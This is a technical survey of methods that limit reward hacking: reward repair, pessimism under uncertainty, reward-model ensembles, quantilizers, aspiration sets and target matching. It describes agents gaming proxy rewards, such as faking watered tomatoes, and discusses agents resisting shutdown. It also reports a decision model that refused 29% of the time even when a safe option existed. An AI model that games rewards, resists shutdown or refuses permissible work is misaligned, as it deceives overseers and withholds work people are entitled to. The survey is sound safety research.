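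In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability P that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. Developers add a small output layer to a language model so that it produces one score per answer, then train it to minimise −log P for the choices people made. If the chosen answer scores 2 points more than the rejected one, P is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points less, the loss is 2.13, and training corrects the scores much more strongly.

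The formula for P is an assumption about people. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* notes that every method of this kind needs one, because a reward function can't be observed directly in any data. A method that infers goals from behaviour might assume, for example, that people discount the future at a constant rate, when they actually discount the near future more steeply. Such assumptions will never be exactly right, so it is very important whether a small error in them produces a small or large error in the reward.

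Comparisons can also narrow down the weights in a written reward formula without fixing a single set. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a method in which people first turn their objectives into measurable outcomes, and an algorithm selects some of these as terms of the reward. Each comparison then rules out some combinations of weights. The method keeps all the combinations that fit every answer, and the comparisons continue until the remaining region is small enough.

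### Repairing a written reward

Learning a reward entirely from comparisons ignores what the designer already knows and takes a lot of labelling. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from the written proxy and use comparisons only to correct it. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), sets

repaired reward = written proxy + g,

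where g is a neural network that begins at zero. An agent trains on the current reward. A person then compares its runs with those of a reference policy, such as one copied from a few human demonstrations. The method refits g to all the comparisons so far, and the cycle repeats.

Two extra terms in the fitting keep the corrections narrow. One keeps g near zero on pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly. On pairs that the proxy ranks incorrectly, the other keeps g near zero for the run that the person preferred. For example, suppose the proxy gives 10 to a run in which self-driving cars block a motorway on-ramp and 6 to a run with normal merging, but the person prefers normal merging. Raising the 6 or lowering the 10 could fix the ranking, and the second term favors lowering the 10. This suits most cases of reward hacking, in which the proxy overrates something. Both terms have less influence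 as comparisons accumulate.

The researchers tested PBRR on four simulated tasks: pandemic rules, insulin dosing, motorway merging, and a grid where the agent should water tomatoes but can stand at a sprinkler that makes them all look watered. They compared it with the two approaches it builds on, training on the written proxy and learning from comparisons. To make the proxy as strong a baseline as possible, they kept the agent close to the reference policy while training on it.

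After two rounds of repair, PBRR earned more true reward than every alternative on three of the four tasks and matched learning from scratch on the fourth, motorway merging. By the end of the comparison budget, it matched or beat every alternative on all four. With nine runs per method, its lead over every alternative was statistically significant in at least one round on every task except merging.

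The tomato grid shows why learning from scratch struggled. In about 1,800 comparisons, the run that visited more tomatoes was always preferred. The learned reward function therefore rewarded the agent for entering any tomato cell, and the agent stayed in one of them. This is the same confusion of means and ends that Marklund and colleagues described. PBRR avoided this mistake, probably because the written proxy already specified most of the correct reward.

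A program rather than people generated the preferences from the true reward, with some noise, and a single round of the pandemic task used 6,241 of them, far more than a panel of experts could easily label. PBRR failed when the researchers replaced the written proxy with a random network, so the designer's proxy has to be roughly right. In the insulin task, the repaired reward led to worse behaviour when the agent trained on it for much longer than it had during the repair. The reference policy mattered less, and a random one worked about as well.

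### Putting a price on uncertainty

PBRR still gives the agent a single reward function. An agent that stays uncertain about the reward needs a rule for turning a range of possible rewards into one score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive such a rule for language models in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. Developers usually train these models to maximise reward minus a penalty, which is the KL coefficient β times the KL divergence from a reference model. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are the same.

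Let p be the distribution of possible rewards for one answer. Now imagine an opponent who can replace p with a worse distribution Q but must pay β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The effective reward is the lowest total that the opponent can reach:

r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p) }.

To solve this, let Z be the average of e^(−r/β) under p. Let Q\* be the distribution p(r)e^(−r/β)/Z, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Substituting Q\* into the definition of KL divergence shows that the expression in braces equals β KL(Q‖Q\*) − β log Z. The first term is never negative and is zero only when Q = Q\*, so the minimum is

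r̃ = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)].

This is a pessimistic average, in which low rewards count for more than high ones. If p is Gaussian (bell-shaped) with mean μ and variance σ², the average of e^(−r/β) is exp(−μ/β + σ²/2β²), and the formula becomes

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β).

The five-outcome example from Wahi shows what this can do. There, an agent that maximised the proxy always picked e. Treat the proxy scores as means, and suppose the agent is less sure about the rarer outcomes. With invented standard deviations and β = 0.25, the effective rewards are:

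| Outcome | True reward | Mean estimate | Standard deviation | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.78 |
| d | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| e | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Caution reverses the ranking of c and e, and the agent now picks the outcome with the highest true reward. The reversal depends on β, because above 0.6 the penalty is too small and e beats c again. The reversal depends even more on the standard deviations. If the agent were as sure about e as about c, e would score 0.98 and win.

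The same researchers show that another, equally standard derivation, without the opponent, gives μ + σ²/(2β). Uncertainty then makes an answer more attractive, so pessimism does not follow from uncertainty alone. Designers choose the pessimistic version because they expect the agent to seek out errors in its favour.

### Ensembles and worst cases

In practice the distribution p often comes from an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately. Developers have combined the models' scores in several ways, and Hahami and colleagues show how each relates to the pessimistic average. The plain mean corresponds to a very large β, and the lowest score to a β near zero. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean corresponds to the case where the scores follow a Gaussian distribution.

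The Gaussian shortcut can be very inaccurate. If eight of ten models score an answer at 1 and two score it at 0, then with β = 0.05 the exact formula gives 0.08, but the shortcut gives −0.98, far below the lowest score. With only five models, the variance estimate also has a typical error of about 71%.

An agent can be pessimistic without an ensemble if the designer is willing to assume how closely the written proxy tracks the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* considers every reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy over the behaviour of a reference policy, and trains the agent to do well under the worst of them. With both rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the improvement in true reward over the reference policy is at least

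ρG − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − G²).

Here ρ is the correlation, G is the gain in proxy reward, and χ² is another measure of how far the agent's behaviour departs from the reference. If G is 1 and χ² is 2, a correlation of 0.8 guarantees an improvement of at least 0.2. A correlation of 0.5 gives −0.37, so improvement is not guaranteed. In five environments, this training achieved better worst-case reward than an earlier method that penalised departures from the reference policy while trusting one proxy. The guarantee lapses if the agent does anything the reference policy never does, because the correlation does not cover such behaviour. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the true reward as unknown, which leads to the separate question of how much an agent must know about it before strong optimisation is safe.

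### What caution costs

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) tested a simpler discount, which divides an action's estimated value by 1 plus a multiple of the uncertainty. The uncertainty combines disagreement among several value estimates with disagreement among three simulated annotators. On a 10 × 10 grid, the goal gave a reward of 10, and three trap cells each gave a reward of 4 even though the designer did not want the agent to visit them. In the last 100 episodes, a standard agent visited traps about 4,290 times and the discounting agent 274 times. Three established methods for limiting an agent's behavior did no better than the standard agent.

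The discounting agent's mean reward was 1.2, compared with 166 for the standard agent. Singha calls this drop intentional, because the standard agent got most of its reward from the traps. That explains the fall from 166, but reaching the goal gave a reward of 10, so a mean of 1.2 may also mean that the agent often failed to do the task. Trap visits alone can't show whether it did, because an agent can avoid the traps without reaching the goal.

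Dividing by uncertainty also makes an action look better when its value is negative. For example, an action worth −10 with a divisor of 2 scores −5. Singha's proofs cover only positive values. Subtracting a penalty, as the Gaussian formula does, avoids this problem.

Caution early in training can also cause problems later. Developers sometimes train a model first on a fixed dataset, keeping it close to a reference model, and then on its own fresh answers. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that, for reasoning models, conservative training in the first stage amplified reward hacking in the second, when the model moved into territory unfamiliar to its reward models. This contradicts the developers' assumption that more restraint in the first stage makes the second safer.

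### When all the candidates share an error

All of these methods assume that uncertainty is high where the reward is wrong, and Singha states this assumption explicitly. It fails if every candidate makes the same mistake, which is likely when developers train an ensemble on the same comparisons, starting from similar language models. If all ten reward models have learned to score confident answers highly, they will give similarly high scores to a confident wrong answer, and the penalty for uncertainty will be close to zero.

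Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each model's error into a part that all models share and a part of its own. For J models whose own errors are independent,

variance of the average's error = shared variance + own variance / J.

If each model's error has a variance of 0.04 that is shared across models and 0.16 that is independent, a single model has an error variance of 0.2. Averaging four models reduces this to 0.08 and averaging sixteen reduces it to 0.05, but no number of models can reduce it below 0.04. Sixteen such models therefore have the same error variance as four fully independent ones, and an unlimited number would only match five.

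Disagreement between the models depends only on the errors they don't share, so it can be high when their average is quite accurate and low when the average is badly wrong. No analysis of the scores alone can reveal the shared error. If the true quality of an answer were 0.3 lower than you thought and every model overrated it by 0.3 more, the scores would be exactly the same, so you couldn't use them to distinguish the two cases.

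Optimisation makes the remaining error matter more. If a system generates K answers and picks the one the models score highest on average, it selects partly for answers they overrate. Afrin and Shihab prove that, under standard assumptions about the errors, those that vary between answers inflate the winner's score by at most √(2v log K) in expectation, where v bounds the spread of the average's error. With v = 0.05, the limit is 0.68 for 100 answers and 0.96 for 10,000. Adding models reduces v, but not below the part that comes from errors the models share.

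Ensembles are still worth having. Afrin and Shihab recount earlier studies which found that ensembles often reduce over-optimisation, especially when their members already differ before they learn to predict preferences. But Eisenstein and colleagues also found failures that every member shared. Gleave and Irving found that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error, and that using it to choose which comparisons to collect was no better than choosing at random.

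Detecting a shared error requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as an exact test or a person who examines the answer. PBRR gets some of this evidence by collecting comparisons on behaviour the current reward has just produced, where its errors are likely to show up. An outside judge also makes mistakes, and each one looks like an error shared by all the reward models. Afrin and Shihab therefore propose using two outside judges with independent errors. Comparing the models with each judge separately, and keeping only the pattern that appears in both comparisons, cancels the judges' noise. An exact program check and a separate model make a more credible pair than two closely related language models, which could share the error they are supposed to reveal.

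## Aiming for good enough instead of the maximum

Pessimism about uncertain rewards fails when all of an agent's reward models share an error. Some researchers therefore prefer to have the agent settle for a good enough score, which works even if nobody knows where the errors are. They argue that a slightly wrong score causes most of its harm when an agent maximizes it, because maximizing leads the agent to the outcomes the score overrates. In the five-outcome example, the overrated outcome is e, and an agent that stopped short of the maximum would usually not choose it.

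### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing something that meets an aspiration level instead of looking for the best. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, give the example of a person who stops searching for an apartment when one is good enough. They study a learning rule that scores each action by multiplying its share of past trials by its average reward minus the aspiration level. If the level is 0.5, an action that averages 0.6 over 80% of the trials scores 0.08, and one that averages 0.7 over the other 20% scores 0.04, so the agent stays with the familiar action. If every action falls short of the level, the scores are negative and the least-tried actions tend to score highest, so the agent explores.

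A badly chosen level defeats the purpose of satisficing. If the level lies between the average rewards of the best and second-best actions, only the best action is good enough, so satisficing becomes optimising. If it lies above the best action's average reward, the agent never stops exploring. In simulations, Shinriki and colleagues reduced the resulting losses by adjusting the level to the evidence.

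A plain satisficer can also choose an extreme action, because the threshold doesn't determine which acceptable action it takes. In the five-outcome example, a proxy threshold of 0.8 allows c, d and e. An agent that picks e meets the threshold but earns a true reward of 0.1. *New paper* (2015), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that a satisficing agent might build a maximiser, since maximising is a very effective way to clear a threshold.

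### Sampling from the best fraction

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, a rule for choosing among good actions. It needs a score, a fraction q and a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution's probability, and picks one at random in proportion to its base probability. With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it approaches a maximiser restricted to actions that the base distribution sometimes takes.

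Let B(a) be the base probability of an action and P(a) the quantilizer's. Actions above the cut-off get P(a) = B(a)/q, those below it get 0, and the action at the cut-off gets whatever probability remains. That remainder is at most B(a)/q as well, because the actions at or above the cut-off have a total base probability of at least q. So for every action,

P(a) ≤ B(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be any cost that the score leaves out, as long as it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

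Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ B(a)c(a).

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the base distribution's, or 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the cost is.

Taylor also proved that no other rule achieves a higher expected score with the same guarantee. Any rule that gave an action a probability above B(a)/q would break the bound in the case where only that action was harmful. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score within this limit by giving the highest-scoring actions B(a)/q each until the probabilities sum to 1.

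### The five outcomes with a quantilizer

In the five-outcome example, outcomes e, d and c have base probabilities of 0.005, 0.035 and 0.16, which add up to 0.2. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 divides each by 0.2, so it picks e with probability 0.025, d with 0.175 and c with 0.8. Its expected true reward is 0.0025 + 0.07 + 0.72, or about 0.79. In the table, an outcome's cost is the amount by which the proxy overrates it, which is 0.52 for d, 0.9 for e and zero for the others.

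| q | Proxy reward | True reward | Expected cost | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base) | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 2.27 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.54 |

The cost equals its limit down to q = 0.1 because d and e are still entirely inside the top fraction. At q = 0.01 the limit is useless because no outcome can have a cost above 0.9.

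Wahi calculated the true reward from best-of-n selection on the same example. Best-of-n draws n outcomes from the base and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Its true reward peaks at about 0.68 with eight draws, then falls towards 0.1 as n increases. (Optimisation under a KL penalty peaks at about 0.67.) The quantilizer does better here because it discards a and b but leaves c, d and e in their original proportions, while best-of-n favours e over d and d over c.

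### Choosing the fraction and the base

A designer can use the bound to choose q. Let k be the base's expected cost, here 0.0227. The true reward is at least the proxy reward minus k/q, so the guaranteed reward is 0.56 at q = 0.5, 0.71 at q = 0.2 and 0.63 at q = 0.1. The guarantee is highest at q = 0.2, where the true reward also peaks. The designer could estimate k by carefully checking a sample of ordinary behaviour, without running the optimised agent. But a sample could easily miss an outcome as rare as e, and the formula multiplies any error in k by 1/q.

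*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) derives a similar rule for an agent that sees false rewards in some states. The agent visits every state, then settles in a random one with an observed reward of at least δ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best guarantee comes from setting δ to 1 minus the square root of the fraction of states that are corrupt. If 1% are corrupt, the agent should accept any state with an observed reward of at least 0.9.

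Quantilization depends on the base distribution being fairly safe. In Wahi's second version of the example, outcome a makes up half of the base distribution and has a true reward of 0, but it has the highest proxy reward, 0.9. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 therefore picks a every time, which is worse than not optimising at all. The bound still holds, but it only limits the expected cost to five times the base cost, which was already 0.45.

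The guarantee also fails if the score badly underrates some actions, because the quantilizer may exclude them. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the best choice depends on the limits of the unscored part of the reward. If that part has an upper limit, quantilizing gives the best worst-case guarantee. If it has only a lower limit, either pure imitation or plain maximisation gives a better guarantee. If it has neither, only imitation guarantees anything. MIRI notes a related difficulty when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. These may cancel out in the base, but a quantilizer can make the bad ones more likely without keeping the good ones.

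Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games by training networks to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but earned its proxy reward for leaning forward. In another, a car between two hills was supposed to reach the finish quickly but earned reward for being far to the right. The third was video pinball, where a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

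Standard reinforcement learning agents exploited the proxy in all three games, and the quantilizers beat them on true reward. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 hopped much better than the plain imitator, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. The theory gives a guarantee only for pinball, so the guarantee did not predict where quantilizers would improve on imitation.

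### Many choices in a row

The bound is much weaker for an agent that quantilizes again at every step. Suppose an agent makes 20 choices and picks from the better half of the base each time. Each action is at most twice as likely as under the base, but a sequence of 20 can be 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely. If the choices are independent and their harms add up, the total expected harm still at most doubles. If the harm comes from a combination, such as 20 lines of code that are harmless separately and dangerous together, the bound guarantees only that expected harm is at most about a million times what it would be under the base.

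The agent could instead rank whole 20-step plans and choose once from the better half. This restores the factor of 2 but loses most of the improvement in score. If scores under the base are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at each step, choosing from the better half at every step averages 0.75 per step. Choosing from the better half of whole plans averages only about 0.55 per step, because good and bad steps mostly cancel out within a long plan.

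### Aiming for a range

Quantilizers still treat a higher score as better. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. The designer picks several evaluation metrics, which are quantities relevant to the task but not necessarily good to increase, and specifies which combinations of their expected totals are acceptable, called the aspiration set. For an agent that should buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each, the metrics are the number of oranges o, the number of apples a and the cost c. The aspiration set contains every combination in which o and a are at least 0, o + a = 10 and c ≤ 10.

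The set must be convex, meaning it contains every point on the line between any two of its points. A random mixture of two acceptable plans is therefore also acceptable. A metric can also record whether an event happened, so a designer can ask for at least a 90% chance of success and at most a 1% chance of an accident without assigning a reward or penalty to either event.

The agent needs a model of its environment, which must be finite and must not let the agent return to a state it has left. The algorithm first works backwards from the end of the task, computing a feasibility set for each state. This set contains every expected future total that some policy could produce from that state. At the end of the task, it contains only zero. To get the set for an action, the algorithm averages the feasibility sets of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and adds what the action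 contributes. To get the set for a state, it takes all random mixtures of the sets for the actions available there.

The agent then works forward, repeating two moves:

1. From state to action, it chooses probabilities for the actions and gives each action its own aspiration set, inside that action's feasibility set, so that the mixture stays inside the current set.
2. From action to next state, it gives each possible next state a feasible aspiration set, so that the average of these sets plus the action's contribution stays inside the action's set.

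Each new aspiration is feasible, so the agent can always continue, and its expected total ends up inside the original set.

### Two steps with one metric

With a single metric, all these sets are intervals. Suppose a warehouse robot has two steps to move boxes, and the designer wants the expected total to be 5 to 7 boxes.

| First action | Boxes moved at once | Boxes the second step can add | Possible expected totals |
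|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 2 | 0 to 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Forklift | 8 | 0 to 6 if the aisle is clear, 0 to 2 if it is blocked (equally likely) | 8 to 12 |

Neither the cart nor the forklift can give an expected total of 5 to 7 by itself. The agent first picks any action, say the cart, and shifts the target interval down to 2 to 4, which the cart can achieve. It then picks a second action to balance the first, here the forklift, and shifts the interval up to 8 to 10. Taking each action with probability 0.5 gives an average of 5 to 7. The algorithm always gives the first action the highest probability that keeps the average on target.

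Suppose the agent randomly selects the forklift. The middle of the forklift's aspiration is 9, a quarter of the way from 8 to 12, so the agent aims a quarter of the way up whichever range comes next. That is 1.5 if the aisle is clear and 0.5 if it is blocked. An interval of width 2 around 1.5 runs from 0.5 to 2.5 and fits. Around 0.5 it would extend below zero, so the agent shrinks it to 0 to 1. The expected total from the forklift is then between 8.25 and 9.75, which is within 8 to 10. If the aisle is blocked, the robot may still move both remaining boxes, but with a probability of at most 0.5.

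Every run in this example moves either at most 4 boxes or at least 8, and only the average across runs is right. That doesn't help someone who needs about six boxes today, so for many tasks the designer would also have to limit the variance. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions whose aspirations are close to the current one, or calculating the variance of the total explicitly.

### Computing cost and leftover freedom

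With several metrics, exact feasibility sets can have very complicated shapes, so the algorithm replaces them with simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. For d metrics, a simplex has d + 1 corners, each of which is the expected total of one fixed reference policy. Preparing for a run takes time proportional to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. During the run, the time per step is proportional to the number of actions and does not depend on the number of states. If the aspiration set is also a simplex, choosing an action takes time of order d⁴ per available action, and passing the aspiration on to the next state takes time of order d³.

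Dima and colleagues could not prove how long it takes to find suitable reference policies. In their experiments on random tree-shaped environments, the number of search rounds grew roughly in proportion to d. They conjecture that this holds more widely.

Many policies can satisfy the same aspiration, so the agent can use other criteria to choose its actions. One proposed safety criterion is "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the future could become if the agent malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. For a state s it is the largest possible entropy of the future, and it satisfies

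H(s) = log Σ exp(H(s, a)),

where the sum runs over the actions and H(s, a) is the corresponding value after taking action a. If a state offers eight actions that each end the task in a predictable way, H is log 8, or about 2.1. With only one such action it is 0. An agent that avoids high values keeps away from positions where a fault could have many different consequences. Another criterion measures how far the agent departs from a default policy, for example one learned from people.

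Minimising any of these criteria would bring back extreme optimisation. Dima and colleagues instead choose actions at random, giving those with better safety scores a higher probability. They argue that a random adequate action is unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way. They offer the criteria as heuristics and do not test whether these reduce harm. Their guarantee also covers only the chosen metrics, whereas the quantilizer's 1/q bound applies to harm that nobody measured.

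### Losing to maximisers, or building one

An agent that stops short of the maximum gives up some performance when the score is right, so companies competing on that score would have a reason to use a maximiser. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* adds that quantilizing takes a lot of computation for the advantage it brings. The simplest method draws many outputs from the base and picks at random from the best fraction, so a quantilizer with q = 0.001 needs about 1,000 draws for one answer. A developer who has made those draws can return the top-scoring one with no extra computation. Training a model to quantilize might avoid the repeated draws, but how to do so is an open problem, according to a 2026 discussion in the newsletter of the research group Forethought.

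MIRI answers the objection about building maximisers by pointing to the base distribution. If people would hand a task over to a maximiser once in a billion decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most once in ten million, however high the expected score for doing it. An aspiration set also offers some protection, but only if it has an upper limit, which a machine that maximised the same metric would overshoot.

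Agents with modest goals may still seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) has formal results that cover quantilizers. Roughly, suppose that shutting down leads to one outcome and staying on leads to three, and that the base gives all four equal probability. Averaged over every ranking of the four outcomes, a quantilizer stays on three quarters of the time, whatever its q. This figure depends on the equal probabilities. If the base almost always accepts shutdown, a quantilizer can make resistance at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the base, so the result mainly strengthens the case for choosing the base carefully.

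An agent can also keep maximising reward but become cautious once it is doing well. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that believes a penalty of −L is possible, although rewards actually lie between 0 and 1. For a single choice with L = 100, an agent that can reliably earn 0.9 should try a new scheme that might earn 1 only if it thinks the chance of the penalty is below about 0.1%. When the value it predicts falls below a fixed threshold, a trusted mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's average performance eventually matches or beats that of its best mentor. They also prove that, for a broad class of simply describable events, its optimising policy will not trigger an event unless a mentor has triggered it first. The mentor plays much the same role as a quantilizer's base, and an unsafe mentor would undermine the guarantee.

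### Tests since 2025

Recent experiments with language models support the claim that stronger selection can make results worse. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that the accuracy of best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, first rises and then falls as n grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes HedgeTune, a method that adjusts how strongly the system favours high scores. HedgeTune clearly beat standard best-of-n with little extra computation. Adjusting this strength is similar to choosing q, but Wahi points out that it requires an independent reward signal, so the developer must already have a better measure of quality than the proxy.

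Correcting the score can also prevent the decline. *From Curiosity to Caution* adds a pessimistic correction, after which accuracy keeps improving as n grows. If such a correction works reliably, a developer can use the extra computation instead of stopping short. Wang and colleagues argue for combining both approaches, because weaker optimisation doesn't repair an unreliable reward and a corrected reward may still fail under very strong optimisation.

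Coding agents show a similar trend. In *SpecBench* (2026), the gap between programs' public and private scores widened as agents spent more steps improving their code. A growing gap is weaker evidence for stopping early than a falling true reward, because both scores can rise while the gap widens.

Other systems use thresholds for only some of their objectives. SITAlign, from *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), maximises one reward while other rewards only have to reach set levels. That can prevent one objective from crowding out the rest, but the model can still exploit errors in the reward it maximises.

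Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*, built a small model that chooses among proposed actions for software agents, using an aspiration level and a hard minimum for each goal. When no option reaches the current aspiration levels, the model lowers the level for a designated goal. When every option falls below at least one minimum, it rejects them all. It did so in all 80 security tests where every option was unacceptable, but so did a simpler model that just had a "none of these" option.

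The aspiration levels mattered when operators changed their priorities. The new model adapted correctly in 98% of paired cases, compared with 73% for a model that received the policy as text in its prompt and 0% for the simpler one. When operators changed a minimum, the new model succeeded in only half of the pairs. Hegelich and colleagues also report that it was less useful, because it refused 29% of the time in tests that included a safe option, compared with 12.5% for the simpler model.

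## Matching a target distribution of outcomes

Aspiration sets constrain only an agent's average results. A designer could also specify a target distribution, which sets how often each outcome should occur, and have the agent match it as closely as possible. If two options score 0.90 and 0.91, a maximiser always takes the second, even if the difference is an error in the score. An agent that matches a sensible target would take both about equally often, so a small error would do little damage.

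### Finding the peak or covering the whole target

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, compare two ways of pursuing a desired distribution. Let p be the distribution of outcomes that the agent's actions produce and τ the target. An "evidence" objective maximises the average of log τ under p, so the agent looks for outcomes that are individually likely under the target. A "divergence" objective minimises

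KL(p‖τ) = −E_p[log τ] − H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy of p, a measure of how spread out it is. The only difference between the two objectives is the entropy term, but its effect is large. In a numerical test, the target was the sum of two bell curves centred on 1 and 4. The evidence objective led to a single sharp spike at the target's highest point, and the divergence objective led to an almost exact match.

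Matching performs worse than maximising when the score is right. Suppose one lever pays out 90% of the time and another 10%. A maximiser always pulls the first and wins 90% of the time. People often pull the second about 10% of the time, as would an agent with a divergence objective, and this reduces their wins to 82%. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the extra exploration may make up for this in environments that change.

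*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to everything an agent senses and represents internally. It defines the "action perception divergence" as the KL divergence between the actual joint distribution of these variables and a target joint distribution. An agent can reduce this divergence through perception, which fits its beliefs to the world, and through action, which changes the world to match them.

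Matching a target distribution resembles active inference, a neuroscience theory that represents an organism's preferences as expectations about what it will observe. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, tested active-inference agents on small control tasks. The agents eventually beat two standard algorithms at balancing a pole, but a basic reinforcement learning method did much better than they did at landing a simulated spacecraft, for reasons that remained unclear.

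### Turning a reward into a target

A designer who has a reward function r can turn it into a target by setting τ(o) = exp(r(o)/β)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then log τ is r/β − log Z, and the divergence becomes

KL(p‖τ) = −E_p[r]/β − H(p) + log Z.

Because the agent can't change Z, multiplying the divergence by β shows that minimising it is the same as maximising E_p[r] + βH(p), the expected reward plus entropy weighted by β. As β approaches 0, the agent becomes an ordinary maximiser. For a fixed β above 0, the scale of the reward matters, unlike for an ordinary maximiser, because doubling every reward squares the ratio between any two target probabilities.

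Designers usually also include a base distribution p₀, so that τ(o) = p₀(o)exp(r(o)/β)/Z. The same substitution gives

β KL(p‖τ) = β log Z − {E_p[r] − β KL(p‖p₀)}.

The expression in braces is the usual training objective for language models, reward minus a KL penalty. The left side reaches its minimum of zero only when p = τ, so the optimal policy is the base model reweighted by the exponential of the scaled reward. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the base model as a prior, the exponential as evidence and the resulting policy as a posterior. On this view, developers who use a KL penalty are already matching a target distribution.

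Hafner and colleagues show how other familiar objectives follow from other targets:

| Target is proportional to | Resulting objective |
|---|---|
| exp(reward) | Reward plus variety of outcomes |
| exp(reward) × how the world behaves without control | Reward minus a penalty for departing from that behaviour |
| exp(reward) × how the world responds to actions × uniform action probabilities | Reward plus variety of actions |
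| exp(reward) × the distribution the agent itself produces | Reward alone |

The third objective is common in robotics, but it offers less protection than the first because an agent can vary its actions and still always reach the same outcome. The last objective is ordinary maximisation, with a target that changes as the agent changes. The framework is general enough to describe any trained system, so a designer can't use it to determine which target is safe. Hafner and colleagues also ran no experiments.

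### The five outcomes, reweighted

In the five-outcome example, the target at strength 1/β = 6 multiplies each base probability by exp(6 × proxy reward). This gives weights of 0.5, 4.46, 19.44, 8.74 and 2.02 for a to e. Dividing each weight by their total, 35.16, gives the probabilities. The table shows the same calculation for other strengths.

| Strength | a | b | c | d | e | Proxy reward | True reward |
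|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.14 |

True reward peaks near strength 6 and then falls, even though the agent matches its target perfectly in every row, so matching does not prevent over-optimisation. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a target that doesn't capture what people want from a model that doesn't reach its target. A better training algorithm fixes only the second problem. Here it would make things worse, because an agent that fell short of the strength-20 target could easily earn more true reward than one that reached it.

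Most of the protection at moderate strengths comes from the base. At strength 6, the proxy alone would make d about twice as likely as c, and c is more likely only because the base favours it over d by more than four to one. Without a base, the target is proportional to exp(strength × proxy reward), and its true reward never exceeds about 0.41 at any strength. The entropy term then gives all five outcomes, including e, equal weight before the proxy reward is applied. The target also depends on how the designer divides up outcomes. If e were split into ten versions with the same score, together they would get ten times the weight.

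### The direction of the divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric. Reverse KL, KL(p‖τ), averages over the outcomes the agent produces, so it heavily penalises the agent for producing outcomes that the target almost rules out. Forward KL, KL(τ‖p), averages over the target, so it penalises the agent for missing outcomes that the target includes. The choice between them matters when the agent can't match the target exactly. If it can, both reach their minimum of zero at the same point.

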